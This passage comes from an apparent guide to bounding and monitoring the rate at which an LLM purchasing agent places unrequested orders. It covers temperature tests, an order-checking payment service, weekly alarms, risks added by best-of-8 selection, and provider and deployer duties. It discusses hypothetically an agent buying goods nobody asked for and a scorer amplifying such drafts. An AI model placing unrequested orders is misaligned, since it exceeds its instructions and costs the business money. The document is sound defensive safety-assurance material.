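| 0.6 | 4,000 | 8 | 0.20% | 0.09–0.39% | Passes |
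| 0.8 | 3,000 | 7 | 0.23% | 0.09–0.48% | Passes |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 19 | 0.63% | 0.38–0.99% | Unclear |

The range stops at 0.8 because the limit of 0.5% lies inside the interval for a temperature of 1.0. The company could do more runs at 1.0, but it does not need a temperature that high. The argument that the range is safe also assumes that nothing unusual happens at untested values such as 0.5 and 0.7. That assumption is reasonable for mistakes the company can correct, because the results at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are so similar.

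Testers submitted 600 rule-breaking orders to the payment service, and it refused all of them. That result alone would still allow a failure rate of about 0.5%. The stronger evidence is that the service's code, which has been reviewed, applies fixed rules to every order, and that the agent has no password for any other way of paying. Neither fact depends on the agent's decoding settings.

The monitoring has to use the requests that the model's server actually receives. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, researchers verified the settings from the final recorded request of each run. The company does the same, and its server rejects any request with settings that aren't permitted.

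Warehouse staff compare each delivery with the original message to get the weekly count of unrequested orders. At a rate of 0.2%, the 2,800 runs in a week would produce five or six such orders, and an alarm set at 12 would go off by chance about once every 80 weeks. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the alarm would have a 74% chance of going off in the first week and a 93% chance of going off within two.

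### Changing from one candidate to best-of-8

Now suppose an engineer wants better orders. The agent will write eight drafts for each request, a scorer will rate them on price and delivery time, and the software will submit the highest-rated one. The model, prompt, temperature and top-p will stay the same.

The evidence for the behaviour claim no longer applies, because it came from an agent without a scorer. If 0.2% of drafts contain something nobody requested and the scorer always gives those drafts the highest scores, 1.6% of runs would end in an unrequested order, more than three times the limit. If the true rate is 0.39%, the top of its interval, 3.1% of runs would end that way. A different scorer could leave the rate at 0.2% or reduce it almost to zero, and the old tests can't show which effect this scorer has.

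The results for temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 also become weaker evidence of safety when the scorer chooses among eight drafts. A higher temperature makes the drafts more varied and gives the scorer more unusual ones to choose from, so the temperature range that was safe with one draft may be too wide with eight.

The claim about the payment service still holds, because the service checks whichever order the software submits. This depends on the scorer choosing an order before any is submitted. If the engineer had the agent complete eight whole runs instead, the agent could place eight orders before the scorer compared them. Each order would be within the limit, but one request could cost up to $16,000.

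The alarm would catch the worst case quickly. At 1.6%, the agent would place about 45 unrequested orders in a week. But those goods would already be on their way, so the company should run the re-test before it makes the change.

Suppose the re-test finds 34 unrequested orders in 4,000 runs, or 0.85%, with an interval of 0.6% to 1.2%. Best-of-8 fails, so the agent stays at one candidate. The company could then add a rule that rejects any draft with an item that isn't in the original message, and run the test again on new requests.

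### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

Only the provider of a hosted model knows how the model samples tokens. The provider should publish the default decoding settings, or at least announce when they change, and keep dated versions of the model available long enough for customers to re-test. When it publishes safety results, it should include the decoding settings, the number of attempts and any selection method. If it sells a mode that draws several candidate outputs, it should test that mode or explain why the ordinary model's results apply.

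The deployer is responsible for everything it adds, including the prompt, tools, gateway, candidates, scorer and fallback models. It also has to set the limit on violations, because only the deployer knows how much harm a mistake would do. A provider's tests can show that a model usually follows instructions, but not how often a particular purchasing agent will misread messages from a particular warehouse.

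If the purchasing agent ran on GPT-6.2, the company would have to replace the temperature and top-p in its entry with the model name, the reasoning effort and the dates of the tests. The entry would also state the assumption that OpenAI hasn't changed how it samples. The company could test this assumption by repeating its setup check every week. It could also ask for a contract that requires OpenAI to give notice of any change. If OpenAI refuses, the company should rely more on the payment service and lower the $2,000 limit.

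A company that deploys an open-weight model also takes on most of the provider's work. The model's maker can recommend settings and publish the tests behind them, but it can't see or control how the company uses the weights. The company chooses the engine, the precision and every decoding setting, and has to produce the evidence for its choices.
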